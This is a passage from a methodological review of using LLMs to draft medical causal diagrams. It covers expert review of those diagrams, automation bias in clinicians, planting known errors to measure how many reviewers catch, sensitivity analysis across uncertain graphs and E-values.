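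Separate review followed by a meeting is a sound way to handle disagreement, but the earlier stages could have caused errors of their own. GPT-4 cannot infer from names alone when the hospital recorded each variable. A search for "risk factors" finds many associations that are not causal. The researchers also assumed that edges with little evidence were probably indirect, but an edge may lack evidence only because nobody has studied it. Any edge they removed at this stage would have been missing from the clinicians' list.

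Zahoor and colleagues then compared the finished diagram with the output of 20 algorithms that used only the patient data. The best F1 score was 0.16, so the algorithms' diagrams had little in common with the reviewed one. This comparison cannot show whether the clinicians' review worked, because the researchers treated the reviewed diagram as correct and the algorithms may have been wrong. To test the review, they would have needed to know which of GPT-4's edges were false.

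### Five rounds of review for MAGIC

A panel can approve a method that leaves out many edges. One example is MAGIC, a method for drawing diagrams of chronic diseases, which Kim, Jang and colleagues presented at a conference in September 2025 in *Enhancing Causal Discovery in Chronic Diseases*. It combines statistics from a Korean national health survey, published clinical information and votes by several unnamed LLMs.

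After five rounds of review and discussion, three clinicians and three statisticians judged the method clinically plausible and methodologically robust. The researchers also compared MAGIC's diagram with a reference diagram they built from the literature and expert consensus. MAGIC's diagram recovered 64% of the reference connections, and only 50% with the right direction.

The published rates imply the following counts:

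| Result | Connections |
|---|---|
| In the reference diagram | 50 |
| Proposed by MAGIC | 34 |
| Proposed with the right direction | 25 |
| Proposed with the wrong direction | 7 |
| Proposed but not in the reference | 2 |
| Missed | 18 |

The last three kinds of error add up to 27, which matches the published SHD. Only two of the 27 were connections that the reference diagram lacked. A reviewer who checked whether the variables in each proposed edge were related would have accepted nearly all the edges and overlooked the 18 omissions.

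Kim and colleagues do not report which edges the panel discussed or changed. The panel may have judged the method as a whole without checking every pair of variables. Either way, its approval is not evidence that the diagram was complete enough for choosing an adjustment set.

Including statisticians on the panel was sensible, since clinicians may not know that adjusting for a collider creates bias. *Causal Preference Elicitation* describes a 2024 case study in which Gururaghavendran and Murray similarly advised against novices using causal discovery software, because choosing the settings and the final adjustment set requires expertise.

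### Hospital events and patients' charts

Vossler, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) describe the most detailed recent workflow in *Expert-Guided g-computation with Large Language Models for Estimating Causal Effects on Timings*. They wanted to predict how much time patients would save if a San Francisco hospital changed its procedures, for instance by completing urgent scans sooner. GPT-5-mini drew a diagram for each hospital stay, in which the variables were events, such as the order for a scan, the report and the patient's discharge, and an edge meant that one event could not happen until another had.

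Five members of the hospital's improvement team, who all co-wrote the study, reviewed diagrams for two proposed changes. The review screen showed one question at a time, with GPT-5-mini's reasoning and supporting quotations from the patient's chart. Reviewers could also see the whole diagram and the full timeline, which averaged about 16,000 words.

Reviewers first decided which events the proposed change would affect directly, then checked what each later event had depended on. To test an edge, they were instructed to ask whether the second event could have happened sooner if the first had happened earlier. Reviewers could add or remove edges between the events on the screen but could not add events. If GPT-5-mini had left out an event that caused a delay, they could only describe the problem in a note.

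The two proposed changes, early discharge planning and faster scans, had 12 cases each. Two people reviewed eight of the 24 cases, and the researchers averaged their judgments without asking them to agree on one diagram. Reviewers kept 92% of the edges they checked for early discharge planning and 94% for faster scans. GPT-5-mini had found 80% and 86%, respectively, of the edges they considered correct. These rates may overstate the model's accuracy because reviewers saw its answer and reasons before giving their own. Reviewers who checked the same edges also rarely agreed on which ones to delete.

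Vossler and colleagues then repeated the calculation with the corrected diagrams, a step that few other workflows include. The estimated time saved was identical in 19 of the 24 cases. For faster scans, however, the average difference was 8.1 hours. That is about 97 hours across 12 cases, all from the few where the estimate changed.

These diagrams are easier to check in one respect than those for a treatment study. A patient's chart may record that a doctor was waiting for a scan, but not that severity confounds a drug's effect on stroke in a whole population.

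### Whether experts or the model should go first

Zahoor et al. and Vossler et al. had a model draft the diagram and experts correct it. The plan by Rodrigues et al. suggests the opposite order, in which experts draw their own diagram first and then respond to another, which an LLM could supply. None of these studies compared the two orders, so the choice depends on what each order is likely to miss.

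Starting with a draft is quicker. In a 12-variable diagram with 29 edges, an expert would make 29 judgments by checking only the edges. But the expert would not consider the 37 pairs with no edge unless the analyst asked about them. A missing variable, such as race in the 15 statin diagrams, would be even harder to notice.

Experts who draw their own diagram first can include things that the model would leave out, such as a hospital's informal rule about who gets the higher dose. The analyst can then compare the two diagrams and list the edges that appear in only one or point in opposite directions. The model's diagram can also help fill gaps in the experts' diagram, much as Mathur and colleagues' combined graph did with the edge from carbon dioxide to injury.

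Experts may also give in too easily when a model challenges them, as the obstetric expert in Komarasamy and colleagues' study may have done. The analyst should therefore keep each expert's first answer and ask the expert to explain any change.

Drawing a whole diagram from nothing may take too long, as Rodrigues and colleagues found. A reasonable compromise is for each expert to answer a few questions before seeing the model's draft:

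- What led doctors to choose this treatment for one patient and not another?
- Which of those reasons also affect the outcome?
- When did the hospital record each variable?
- What important influence is missing from the list?

Vossler and colleagues used this order in another part of their study, where four clinicians ranked three proposed changes before seeing the estimated ranking. This let the researchers see where the clinicians really disagreed with the estimates.

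### Ranking edges by their effect on the adjustment set

Experts should spend most of their time on the few edges that could change the result. An analyst can find them without knowing which edges are wrong:

1. Enter the proposed diagram in software such as DAGitty and note the smallest valid adjustment set.
2. Delete one edge, note the new set and put the edge back. Then reverse the same edge and note the set again.
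3. Repeat this for every edge, and try adding an edge in each direction between every unconnected pair.
4. Send experts the pairs that changed the set first.

In the drug example, suppose the LLM has wrongly drawn hospital admissions during follow-up as a cause of both dose and outcome, but the rest of its diagram is correct. The analyst therefore adjusts for severity and admissions, and estimates an effect of +0.3 when the true effect is −0.4. The table shows what happens when the analyst changes one edge at a time.

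| Edge in the LLM's diagram | Adjustment set if deleted | Adjustment set if reversed | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions → dose | severity | severity | −0.4 |
| Admissions → outcome | severity | loop | −0.4 |
| Severity → dose | admissions | admissions | +0.43 |
| Severity → outcome | admissions | loop | +0.43 |
| Dose → later blood pressure | no change | severity, admissions and blood pressure | +0.3 if deleted, +0.37 if reversed |
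| Later blood pressure → outcome | no change | no change | +0.3 |
| Dose → outcome | no change | loop | +0.3 |

The first five edges can change the adjustment set, so experts should review them before the other two. Of these five, the two admissions edges are the highest priority, because changing either one moves the estimate by 0.7 and reverses its sign, whereas no other change moves it by more than 0.13.

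An expert can check the first edge by finding out when the hospital counted the admissions. If it counted them after doctors had set the dose, the admissions could not have affected the dose, and the edge has to be reversed or removed. Either change corrects the estimate, even though the edge from admissions to outcome is still wrong.

An edge can point the wrong way even if reversing it creates a loop. For example, reversing only admissions → outcome creates a loop, but reversing both admissions edges produces the true diagram. When one reversal creates a loop, the analyst should also try reversing the other edges of the same variable.

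Testing unconnected pairs is as important as testing existing edges. In this diagram, connecting any of the three unconnected pairs either leaves the set unchanged or creates a loop. But if the LLM had omitted severity → dose, adding it would change the set, and an analyst who tested only the existing edges would miss this error. A ranking cannot include a variable that is absent from the diagram, so experts still need the open question about missing influences.

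Ranking edges by adjustment set can give a very different order from ranking them by fit, which would never single out a reversed edge from severity to dose. In *Targeted Causal Elicitation*, Ibrahim, John and colleagues propose a related method that asks an expert the questions most informative about one particular causal effect. It also allows for the expert's possible biases.

Analysts should not show reviewers the estimates in the last column, because an expert who believes the drug works might favour the diagram that makes it look effective. It is safer to show only the order of the questions and to settle the edges before anyone sees the results.

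### A record for each edge

A short record lets another researcher check why an edge is in the diagram. Rodrigues and colleagues suggest justifying each path in writing where possible. The table shows an invented record for the proposed edge from admissions to dose.

| Field | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | When each variable was measured, and whether the cause could come first | Doctors set the dose on the first day. The hospital counted admissions over the next year. |
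| Mechanism | How the first variable would change the second | None for this dose. An admission could change a later dose, which would need its own variable. |
| Evidence | The exact source, its design and what it adjusted for | The LLM cited a cohort study, but that study counted admissions before treatment. |
| Population | Whom the evidence covers and whether they resemble the study's patients | The cohort had similar patients but measured a different variable. |
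| Reviewer | Who answered, their expertise and their first answer | A cardiologist and a pharmacist answered separately. Both rejected the edge. |
| Decision | Keep, delete, reverse or unsure, with the reason and any change to the adjustment set | Reverse, because of the dates. Admissions leave the adjustment set. |

Timing comes first because it can settle an edge's direction without medical debate. Mechanism and evidence need separate entries, since an LLM can supply a convincing mechanism for almost any edge. The evidence entry should record whether a study found an association or estimated a causal effect, and somebody should open the source to confirm that it exists.

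Whether an edge belongs in the diagram can depend on the population. Severity affects dose at a hospital where doctors tailor the dose to the patient, but not at one that gives every patient the same dose. Experts from the two hospitals might therefore give different answers, and both could be right.

Reviewers should give a reason for keeping an edge as well as for deleting one. Vossler and colleagues asked reviewers for a brief reason only when they answered no for an event that GPT-5-mini had marked as directly affected. Accepting the model's suggestion therefore took less work than rejecting it, which could encourage a tired reviewer to agree.

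The record should also cover missing edges, at least for pairs of variables where adding one would change the adjustment set. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the experts ruled out an effect or never discussed it. If reviewers cannot agree, "unsure" is a better entry than a forced consensus, because the analyst can then estimate the effect under both versions of the diagram.

Software can make these records easier to maintain. *DAGLIVE*, by Srivastava, Sharma and colleagues (November 2026), presents a web application that uses an LLM to extract variables and edges from a research question or study documents. Reviewers can edit the result, attach evidence to each pathway and compare earlier versions of the diagram. The researchers do not report how accurate the extracted edges are, so there is better support for using the application to track decisions than to supply edges.

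## How many wrong edges expert review catches

Nobody knows what share of wrong edges expert review catches, because no published study appears to have put known errors into an LLM's medical causal diagram and counted how many clinicians found. Studies of people reviewing causal graphs give some clues, and trials in which physicians received wrong LLM advice give firmer numbers for a related task.

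Zhang and colleagues came closest to directly testing how many wrong edges experts catch. All three of their experts corrected a reversed edge in CausalChat, but each had only one such edge to find, and three out of three is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 44%.

### Sixty graphs reviewed by medical students

Rosenbaum, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *MedG–KRP*, had GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and PalmyraMed 70B draw graphs for 20 conditions, such as asthma and lung cancer. PalmyraMed had extra training on medical text. Each model named up to three causes and three effects of the condition, did the same for each of those concepts, and then judged, for every pair of concepts, whether each caused the other.

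Three medical students scored each graph from 1 to 4 for accuracy and for comprehensiveness. The researchers also looked for each edge in BIOS, a large biomedical knowledge graph that links medical concepts through many kinds of relationships.

| Model | Accuracy, students | Comprehensiveness, students | Edges matched in BIOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.37 | 3.23 | 16% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.28 | 3.00 | 20% |
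| PalmyraMed 70B | 3.13 | 2.97 | 24% |

The students rated GPT-4's graphs highest, but those graphs scored lowest against BIOS. PalmyraMed's results were the reverse, perhaps because GPT-4's errors were more convincing. On average, the students rated GPT-4's graphs as better than "mostly accurate", although 84% of the edges had no match in BIOS. If those unmatched edges are wrong, the students missed most of the errors.

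But BIOS may be a poor reference. The researchers counted an edge as a miss whenever BIOS had no counterpart for either of the edge's concepts. They suspect that PalmyraMed learned from sources similar to those behind BIOS, so its terms matched more often. They also ignored links that only place a concept in a category, which left some concepts in BIOS unreachable.

The second explanation is more convincing. If the BIOS count were right, even the best model would have got three quarters of its edges wrong, which is hard to believe for conditions as familiar as asthma and diabetes. The test also ignored direction and accepted any chain of up to seven links, so a reversed or indirect edge could pass. Whether an edge matches BIOS is therefore only weak evidence of whether it is right.

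The students did notice that PalmyraMed often confused direct causes with risk factors and that its output included the model's own name in the names of some medical concepts. GPT-4's graphs may still contain persuasive errors. To look for them, specialists could judge a sample of the edges not found in BIOS, without knowing which model produced each one.

The study can't show what share of wrong edges reviewers catch, because the students scored whole graphs instead of single edges. Their scores sometimes differed widely. For Llama's graph of spontaneous coronary artery dissection, a tear in a heart artery, the published mean and variance imply that one student gave the lowest possible score for comprehensiveness and the other two gave the highest.

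Reviewers who check single edges disagree too. In *C²DLM* (2025), two people with science or engineering degrees checked the same 311 non-medical causal links from an LLM. One marked 3 as wrong and the other 11. If the stricter rater was right, the other caught at most 27% of the wrong links. People also disagree about which causal links a text contains. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), two people judged which directed links a set of clinical descriptions contained, and their agreement was 0.631, where 1 is perfect.

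### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and ignore information that contradicts it. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer a person sees, even while correcting it.

Suppose an LLM draws an edge from hospital admissions to dose. A reviewer with automation bias accepts the edge even though the dates in the records rule it out. An anchored reviewer may delete that edge but leave the rest of the diagram much as the LLM drew it, even though they would have drawn a quite different diagram from scratch.

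Wrong suggestions can make experts much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Reviewers could come to trust an LLM in the same way if its first ten edges are sensible.

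*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found both biases in pathology. Time pressure strengthened anchoring. More experienced participants relied less on the AI, but they may also have underused good advice.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) suggests that LLMs might worsen automation bias because they explain their advice fluently. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

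### Physicians who received wrong advice

In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Half got the original suggestions, and the other half got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. About 70% of the participants chose to consult the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician.

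Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% with the original suggestions and 73.3% with the flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. But no group worked without an LLM, so part of the gap may have arisen because good advice helped one group, not because bad advice harmed the other.

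In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either without help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The next table shows how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 when both its diagnosis and explanation were wrong.

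| GPT-4's output | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 30.6% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 30.4% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 80.0% |

For the list, the figure counts only agreement with the top diagnosis. Some radiologists would have made the same mistakes without help, so these rates overstate GPT-4's influence.

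In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, a study without random assignment, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an LLM's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when physicians had been right and the LLM was wrong, they kept the right answer in only 31 of 48 cases (65%).

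When physicians thought that at least one source supported the wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. The sources may not have caused all of this difference, because physicians who were already unsure may have been more inclined to see support. Reviewers of causal diagrams could still be misled in a similar way, because a paper that reports only an association can seem to support a wrong edge.

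An experiment on judging a treatment's effect comes closer to causal review, although it used simple patient labels instead of an LLM. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, showed 105 physicians 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were false. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the correct rating of the drug's effectiveness was 50 out of 100.

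The physicians rated the drug at 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. They had treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients, so on average they saw only about three of the 30 go untreated and had little chance to learn how many would have recovered without the drug. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and physicians still did not realise this. A reviewer who looks at patient data with the LLM's edge in mind could make a similar mistake.

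None of these rates applies directly to causal diagrams. Physicians diagnose patients every day and often learn later whether they were right, while nobody gets that feedback about an edge. But reviewers of a diagram can take more time and look things up.

### The chance that no wrong edge survives

Suppose a draft diagram contains nine wrong edges, the number of spurious edges in Claude's and Gemini's pregnancy graphs, and a reviewer has an independent 80% chance of catching each one. The chance of catching all nine is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. On average, 1.8 wrong edges remain after review.

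If two reviewers each miss 20% of wrong edges and their mistakes are independent, both miss a given wrong edge 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Together they catch 96% of wrong edges, compared with 80% for one reviewer. If they miss exactly the same edges, the second reviewer catches no additional ones.

| Reviewers | Chance of catching each edge | Chance that none of nine survives | Average number that survive |
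|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 13% | 1.8 |
| Two with the same blind spots | 80% | 13% | 1.8 |
| Two, the second catching half of what the first misses | 90% | 39% | 0.9 |
| Two with independent mistakes | 96% | 69% | 0.4 |

Two cardiologists who trained on the same trials may both accept a wrong edge that those trials seem to support. They may also both accept a wrong edge because they read the same persuasive explanation from the LLM.

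A catch rate of 80% may be too high for persuasive errors. Physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study kept their correct answers 65% of the time. At that rate, one reviewer would have a 2% chance of catching all nine errors.

The analyst needs to catch only the critical wrong edges. If two of the nine are critical and no harder to spot than the rest, one reviewer has a 64% chance of catching both, and two independent reviewers have a 92% chance between them.

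Adding reviewers also removes more correct edges if one objection is enough to delete an edge. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of correct edges, two independent reviewers will together reject 19%. These could include the edge from severity to dose, and losing that edge is itself a critical error. Reviewers should therefore discuss each objection and delete the edge only if the discussion supports deleting it.

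### Planting known errors

An analyst can estimate a review's catch rate by putting errors into the diagram on purpose:

1. A colleague who will not take part in the review adds some wrong edges, reverses some correct ones and removes others. The errors should resemble those that LLMs make, and the colleague must be certain that they are errors. Dates can provide that certainty for reversed edges.
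2. The LLM writes a reason for each planted edge, so that it looks like all the others.
3. Reviewers judge the diagram separately, without knowing which edges are planted.
4. The colleague counts how many planted errors each reviewer caught, and how many sound edges each one rejected.
5. The colleague restores the original diagram before anybody uses it.

A reviewer who rejects every edge would catch all the planted ones, so a study must also count the sound edges that reviewers reject. Removed edges need a separate count because a reviewer may be good at rejecting wrong edges but poor at noticing missing ones.

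A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches errors. If a reviewer catches 8 of 10 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 49% to 94%. The reviewer's chance of catching all of nine real errors could therefore be anywhere from under 1% to almost 60%. Catching 40 of 50 would narrow the interval to between 67% and 89%, but a typical diagram is too small to hold 50 planted errors. A research group could spread them over several projects.

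The test can also show whether reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose two reviewers each catch 8 of 10 planted errors and both miss the same two. If their mistakes were independent and all ten errors were equally hard to catch, the two they missed would match only 1 time in 45.

Reviewers should be told that the diagram may contain planted errors, if only because they are giving up their time to check it. But the warning may make them more careful than usual, which would make the share of wrong edges they catch higher than in ordinary reviews.

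Software researchers have already run a test of this kind. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) had 34 students look for flaws, such as contradictions and ambiguous wording, in descriptions of two video games. The researchers had planted some of the flaws and agreed on a full answer key. Each student checked one description with ChatGPT's help and the other without.

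Students checking software requirements had detection scores about 8% lower with ChatGPT, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped. This is weak evidence even for that task, and little can be inferred from it about clinicians checking a diagram that an LLM drew. The study planted 40 flaws across 79 requirements, which shows that a planted-error test is practical.

### Remedies

Some evidence supports asking reviewers for their own judgment before they see the LLM's answer. Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, ran experiments with 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. According to Columbia DBMI's summary of the research, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, but they deferred to it more if they saw its suggestion first.

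Having experts answer first is an incomplete remedy, because the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did so and still gave up 17 of 48 right answers. The order may also matter less for overall accuracy than for catching errors. In the randomised trial reported in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second.

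The evidence is mixed on whether hiding the LLM's reasons helps. *AI Consilium* also cites a study in which LLM explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. But in Spitzer and colleagues' trial, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no help and by 7.2 points over a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

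GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning did not clearly help radiologists catch its errors; they followed wrong diagnoses about equally often with and without it. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not, so some of the benefit of the reasoning probably came from better advice. When Spitzer and colleagues analyzed only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. A sensible compromise is to show the reasons only after the reviewer has given a first answer.

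According to Columbia DBMI, medical students deferred noticeably more to wrong advice than practising physicians did. But even senior reviewers may share blind spots if they all come from one specialty. A pharmacist, for example, may know a prescribing rule that cardiologists don't.

No study appears to have compared how well mixed panels and single-profession panels catch wrong causal edges. Mixing professions is not enough on its own, since MAGIC's mixed panel approved a method that left out many edges. A study that planted errors in timing, local practice and collider bias would show which reviewers catch which kind.

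Requiring reviewers to give a reason for accepting an edge has the least evidence supporting it, and a tired reviewer could repeat the LLM's explanation. The analyst can make this harder by asking for a fact the LLM did not supply, such as the date of a measurement or the hospital's rule for choosing a dose.

Training alone does not solve the problem, because all the physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed their 20-hour course and still did worse when given flawed advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

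### Whether review cancels the time saved

An LLM can draft a diagram in minutes, but this may save no time overall if two experts then have to check everything. Related studies support this concern. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised trial in which physicians using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. In Broccia and colleagues' experiment, students saved no significant time with ChatGPT.

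The time needed for review depends mainly on how much evidence reviewers have to look up. If each judgment takes five minutes, two reviewers need a combined total of about five hours for the 29 edges of a typical published diagram, or 11 hours for all 66 pairs of its variables. If each edge needs an hour of reading, they need 58 hours for the 29 edges alone. For comparison, the workshop on online consultations took 50 hours of participants' time.

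A diagram drawn by hand needs much of the same reading and checking as an LLM's draft, though researchers often skip it. A fair comparison would therefore be between an LLM's draft and a hand-drawn diagram after both have been reviewed. No study appears to have timed both and counted the errors left in each, so an analyst can't assume that the LLM saves time overall.

Analysts can reduce the work of review by having one reviewer check the whole diagram and a second judge only the pairs of variables that could change the adjustment set. Much of a full second review would probably not change the result, just as reviewers' corrections left most of Vossler and colleagues' estimates unchanged.

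## Analysing and reporting when doubt remains

Even careful reviewers will mark some edges "unsure". It is better to estimate the effect under every graph that reviewers have not ruled out and report all the estimates, because picking the likelier version of each edge and reporting one estimate hides that doubt from readers.

### One estimate for each surviving graph

Suppose the records in the invented drug example contain one undated blood pressure reading per patient. If staff took the reading after the first dose, the drug may have changed it, and the analyst should adjust only for severity. If they took it before, the reading may have influenced the dose, and the analyst should adjust for it too. The estimates are −0.4 and −0.1, respectively.

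The drug helps under both graphs, but the benefit is four times as large under one as under the other. That agreement may be enough for a clinician who only needs to know whether the drug works, but not for one who must weigh the benefit against side effects.

Averaging the two estimates would give −0.25, which is wrong under either graph. A graph with no edge between dose and blood pressure also gives −0.4, but having two graphs that give −0.4 and one that gives −0.1 doesn't make −0.4 twice as likely.

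Each estimate also has a margin of error. The table shows approximate 95% confidence intervals for studies the size of the life-support and pregnancy groups.

| Patients | Reading after first dose | Reading before first dose | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | −0.67 to −0.13 | −0.37 to 0.17 | −0.67 to 0.17 |
| 3,856 | −0.44 to −0.36 | −0.14 to −0.06 | −0.44 to −0.06 |

If the true graph is in the set, and the analyst chose the set before seeing any results, the full range will contain the true effect at least 95% of the time. In the small study, this range includes a harmful effect. In the large study it doesn't, but it is still wide, and recruiting more patients would barely narrow it.

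### Doubtful edges in combination

Suppose the severity reading has no date either. If the dose came first, it may have changed severity. Severity would then be a mediator, and the analyst should not adjust for it.

| | Severity before first dose | Severity after first dose |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure after first dose | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Blood pressure before first dose | −0.1 | +0.1 |

Changing either edge alone leaves the drug looking helpful, but changing both makes it look harmful. An analyst who varied one edge at a time would miss this.

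The data cannot show which of the four graphs is right, because all four fit equally well if the one that gives −0.1 includes an edge from severity to blood pressure. An expert might still notice that sicker patients have lower blood pressure in these data. That would be strange before treatment, but it makes sense if the sickest patients had already taken the highest doses.

Each undecided pair of variables has up to three options: an arrow one way, an arrow the other way or no arrow. Five undecided pairs therefore allow up to 243 graphs, and ten allow up to 59,049, before the analyst removes those with loops. Many of these graphs share an adjustment set, so the analyst needs only one regression for each distinct set.

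The range is useful only if the analyst has chosen the set of graphs well. If the set leaves out the true graph, the range can be misleadingly narrow. Keeping a graph that the dates rule out makes the range needlessly wide. For example, it would extend to +0.3 if the analyst kept the graph in which later hospital admissions affect the dose.

*DAG With Omitted Objects Displayed (DAGWOOD)* (2020) describes a way to find alternatives that reviewers may have overlooked. It starts with the analyst's diagram and lists the changes that would undermine it. A diagram with one treatment, one outcome and one confounder has five such alternatives:

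- The analyst left out a known confounder.
- There is a confounder that nobody knows about.
- The outcome affects the treatment.
- The supposed confounder is a mediator.
- The supposed confounder is a collider.

The analyst then has to justify treating each alternative as impossible or negligible. If the analyst can't do this for a graph in which the variable is a mediator or collider, they should add that graph to the set. A confounder that is missing from the graph and was never measured needs a different kind of analysis.

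### Searching a large set of graphs

*Your Assumed DAG is Wrong and Here's How To Deal With It* (Padh, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for sets of graphs too large to check one by one. The analyst sorts possible edges into sure, forbidden and uncertain. If experts have reviewed an LLM's draft graph, these groups could be the edges they confirmed, rejected and marked "unsure".

In one of their examples, four variables have three uncertain edges. Including or omitting each one makes eight combinations, of which three contain loops, so five graphs remain. In larger problems, the method searches for the lowest and highest estimates without visiting every graph:

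1. Software gives each uncertain edge an adjustable score and uses the scores to draw a graph.
2. It finds a valid adjustment set for that graph and estimates the effect from the data.
3. It changes the scores to favour graphs with lower estimates, with a penalty for loops.
4. It repeats these steps to find the lowest estimate, then searches in the same way for the highest.

An alternative version orders the variables first, which prevents loops. The running time of both versions stayed nearly constant as the number of graphs grew.

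In simulations with randomly chosen uncertain edges, the range contained the true effect 97% to 100% of the time, depending on the version and the type of data, but the ranges were on average more than twice as wide as those from checking every graph. Padh and colleagues explain that the search can miss the exact limits and that they widened the ranges to allow for sampling error. In the drug example, making the range of −0.4 to −0.1 2.5 times as wide, with the same centre, would give about −0.63 to +0.13, which would no longer show that the drug helps. Checking every graph is better when there are only a few.

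In the simulations, the set also always contained the true graph, because the researchers started with a known graph and marked some of its edges as uncertain. The high success rate is therefore evidence that the search works, but not that experts or LLMs will supply a set that contains the true graph.

Padh and colleagues also tried the method on data from a trial of specialist home visits for babies with low birth weight. The version they used had 747 children and simulated test scores, with a known treatment effect of 4.7. Earlier researchers had deliberately introduced some bias into the data. Padh and colleagues ran a causal discovery algorithm on the variables in different orders instead of asking experts. They treated an edge as certain if it always appeared and as forbidden if it never did.

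The resulting range, 2.4 to 7.2, contains the true effect. But the lower limit had a standard deviation of about 2 across resamples of the children, so another sample could easily have put it near zero.

The method assumes that the data include every confounder. Padh and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use, since real studies almost always miss some. If nobody recorded severity in the drug example, every graph in the set could give a biased estimate, and even a narrow range could be wrong.

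### The E-value

The E-value, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017, measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away a result. It uses the risk ratio, which is the risk in treated patients divided by the risk in untreated patients. For a risk ratio (RR) above 1, the formula is:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Suppose a study finds a risk ratio of 0.80 for stroke, meaning that patients who took a drug had a one-fifth lower risk than those who did not. For a ratio below 1, the analyst first takes the reciprocal, 1 ÷ 0.80 = 1.25. The E-value is then 1.25 + √(1.25 × 0.25), or about 1.81.

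An unmeasured confounder could therefore explain the whole benefit if, after adjustment for the measured confounders, its risk ratios with treatment and with stroke were both 1.81. The formula comes from a limit on how much a confounder can distort a result. If its risk ratios with treatment and outcome are a and b, it can change the study's risk ratio by a factor of at most a × b ÷ (a + b − 1). When both are 1.81, the maximum factor is 1.25.

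The two risk ratios don't have to be equal. A confounder with a ratio of 1.5 for treatment could also explain the result if its ratio for stroke were 2.5. The confounder must also bias the result in the direction of the observed effect. If doctors give the drug to sicker patients, unmeasured severity makes the drug look worse, so it cannot explain an apparent benefit.

The analyst should also calculate the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closest to 1. If that limit were 0.94, its E-value would be only 1.32, so a much weaker confounder could make the result compatible with no effect.

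An E-value does not show whether the analyst was right to adjust for a variable. Adjusting for a mediator can make the estimate wrong even when no confounder is missing. Adjusting for a collider can create a large false effect, and because a larger effect gives a larger E-value whatever its cause, the E-value for a bad analysis can look reassuring.

### LLMs and E-values

*Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* tested whether ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could calculate E-values. The researchers gave the models the main details of four published studies but not the formula. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini matched all 11 published E-values, while DeepSeek's errors ranged from −0.01 to +0.23.

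The calculation takes seconds on a calculator, so matching the published values saves little work. Copying the formula from this study is also risky, because for a risk ratio of 0.80 the printed version gives 1.20, while the study's own table has the correct value of 1.81.

It is harder to judge whether a strong enough confounder is likely to exist. The researchers asked the models how likely unmeasured confounding was to explain each result, with "unlikely", "possibly" and "highly likely" as the possible answers. DeepSeek answered "possibly" all 11 times. The other models mostly gave more cautious answers for smaller E-values, but sometimes disagreed. For an E-value of 1.39 in a study of Alzheimer's treatment, Claude and Gemini chose "highly likely" and ChatGPT chose "possibly".

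The researchers considered the answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini appropriate because they largely followed the size of the E-value. This is weak evidence of judgement, because a simple rule with two cut-off points would do the same. Whether an E-value of 1.39 is small depends on what could confound that study.

The unmeasured confounders that the models suggested can help with this judgement. For a study of smoking and lung scarring, all four models named workplace exposures such as dust. An analyst could look up how strongly such an exposure is associated with smoking and with lung scarring, and compare those figures with the E-value.

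The suggestions still need expert review. For the Alzheimer's study, Gemini's list included whether patients kept taking their medicine. Patients can only do that after starting treatment, so it cannot confound the decision to start.

### Negative controls

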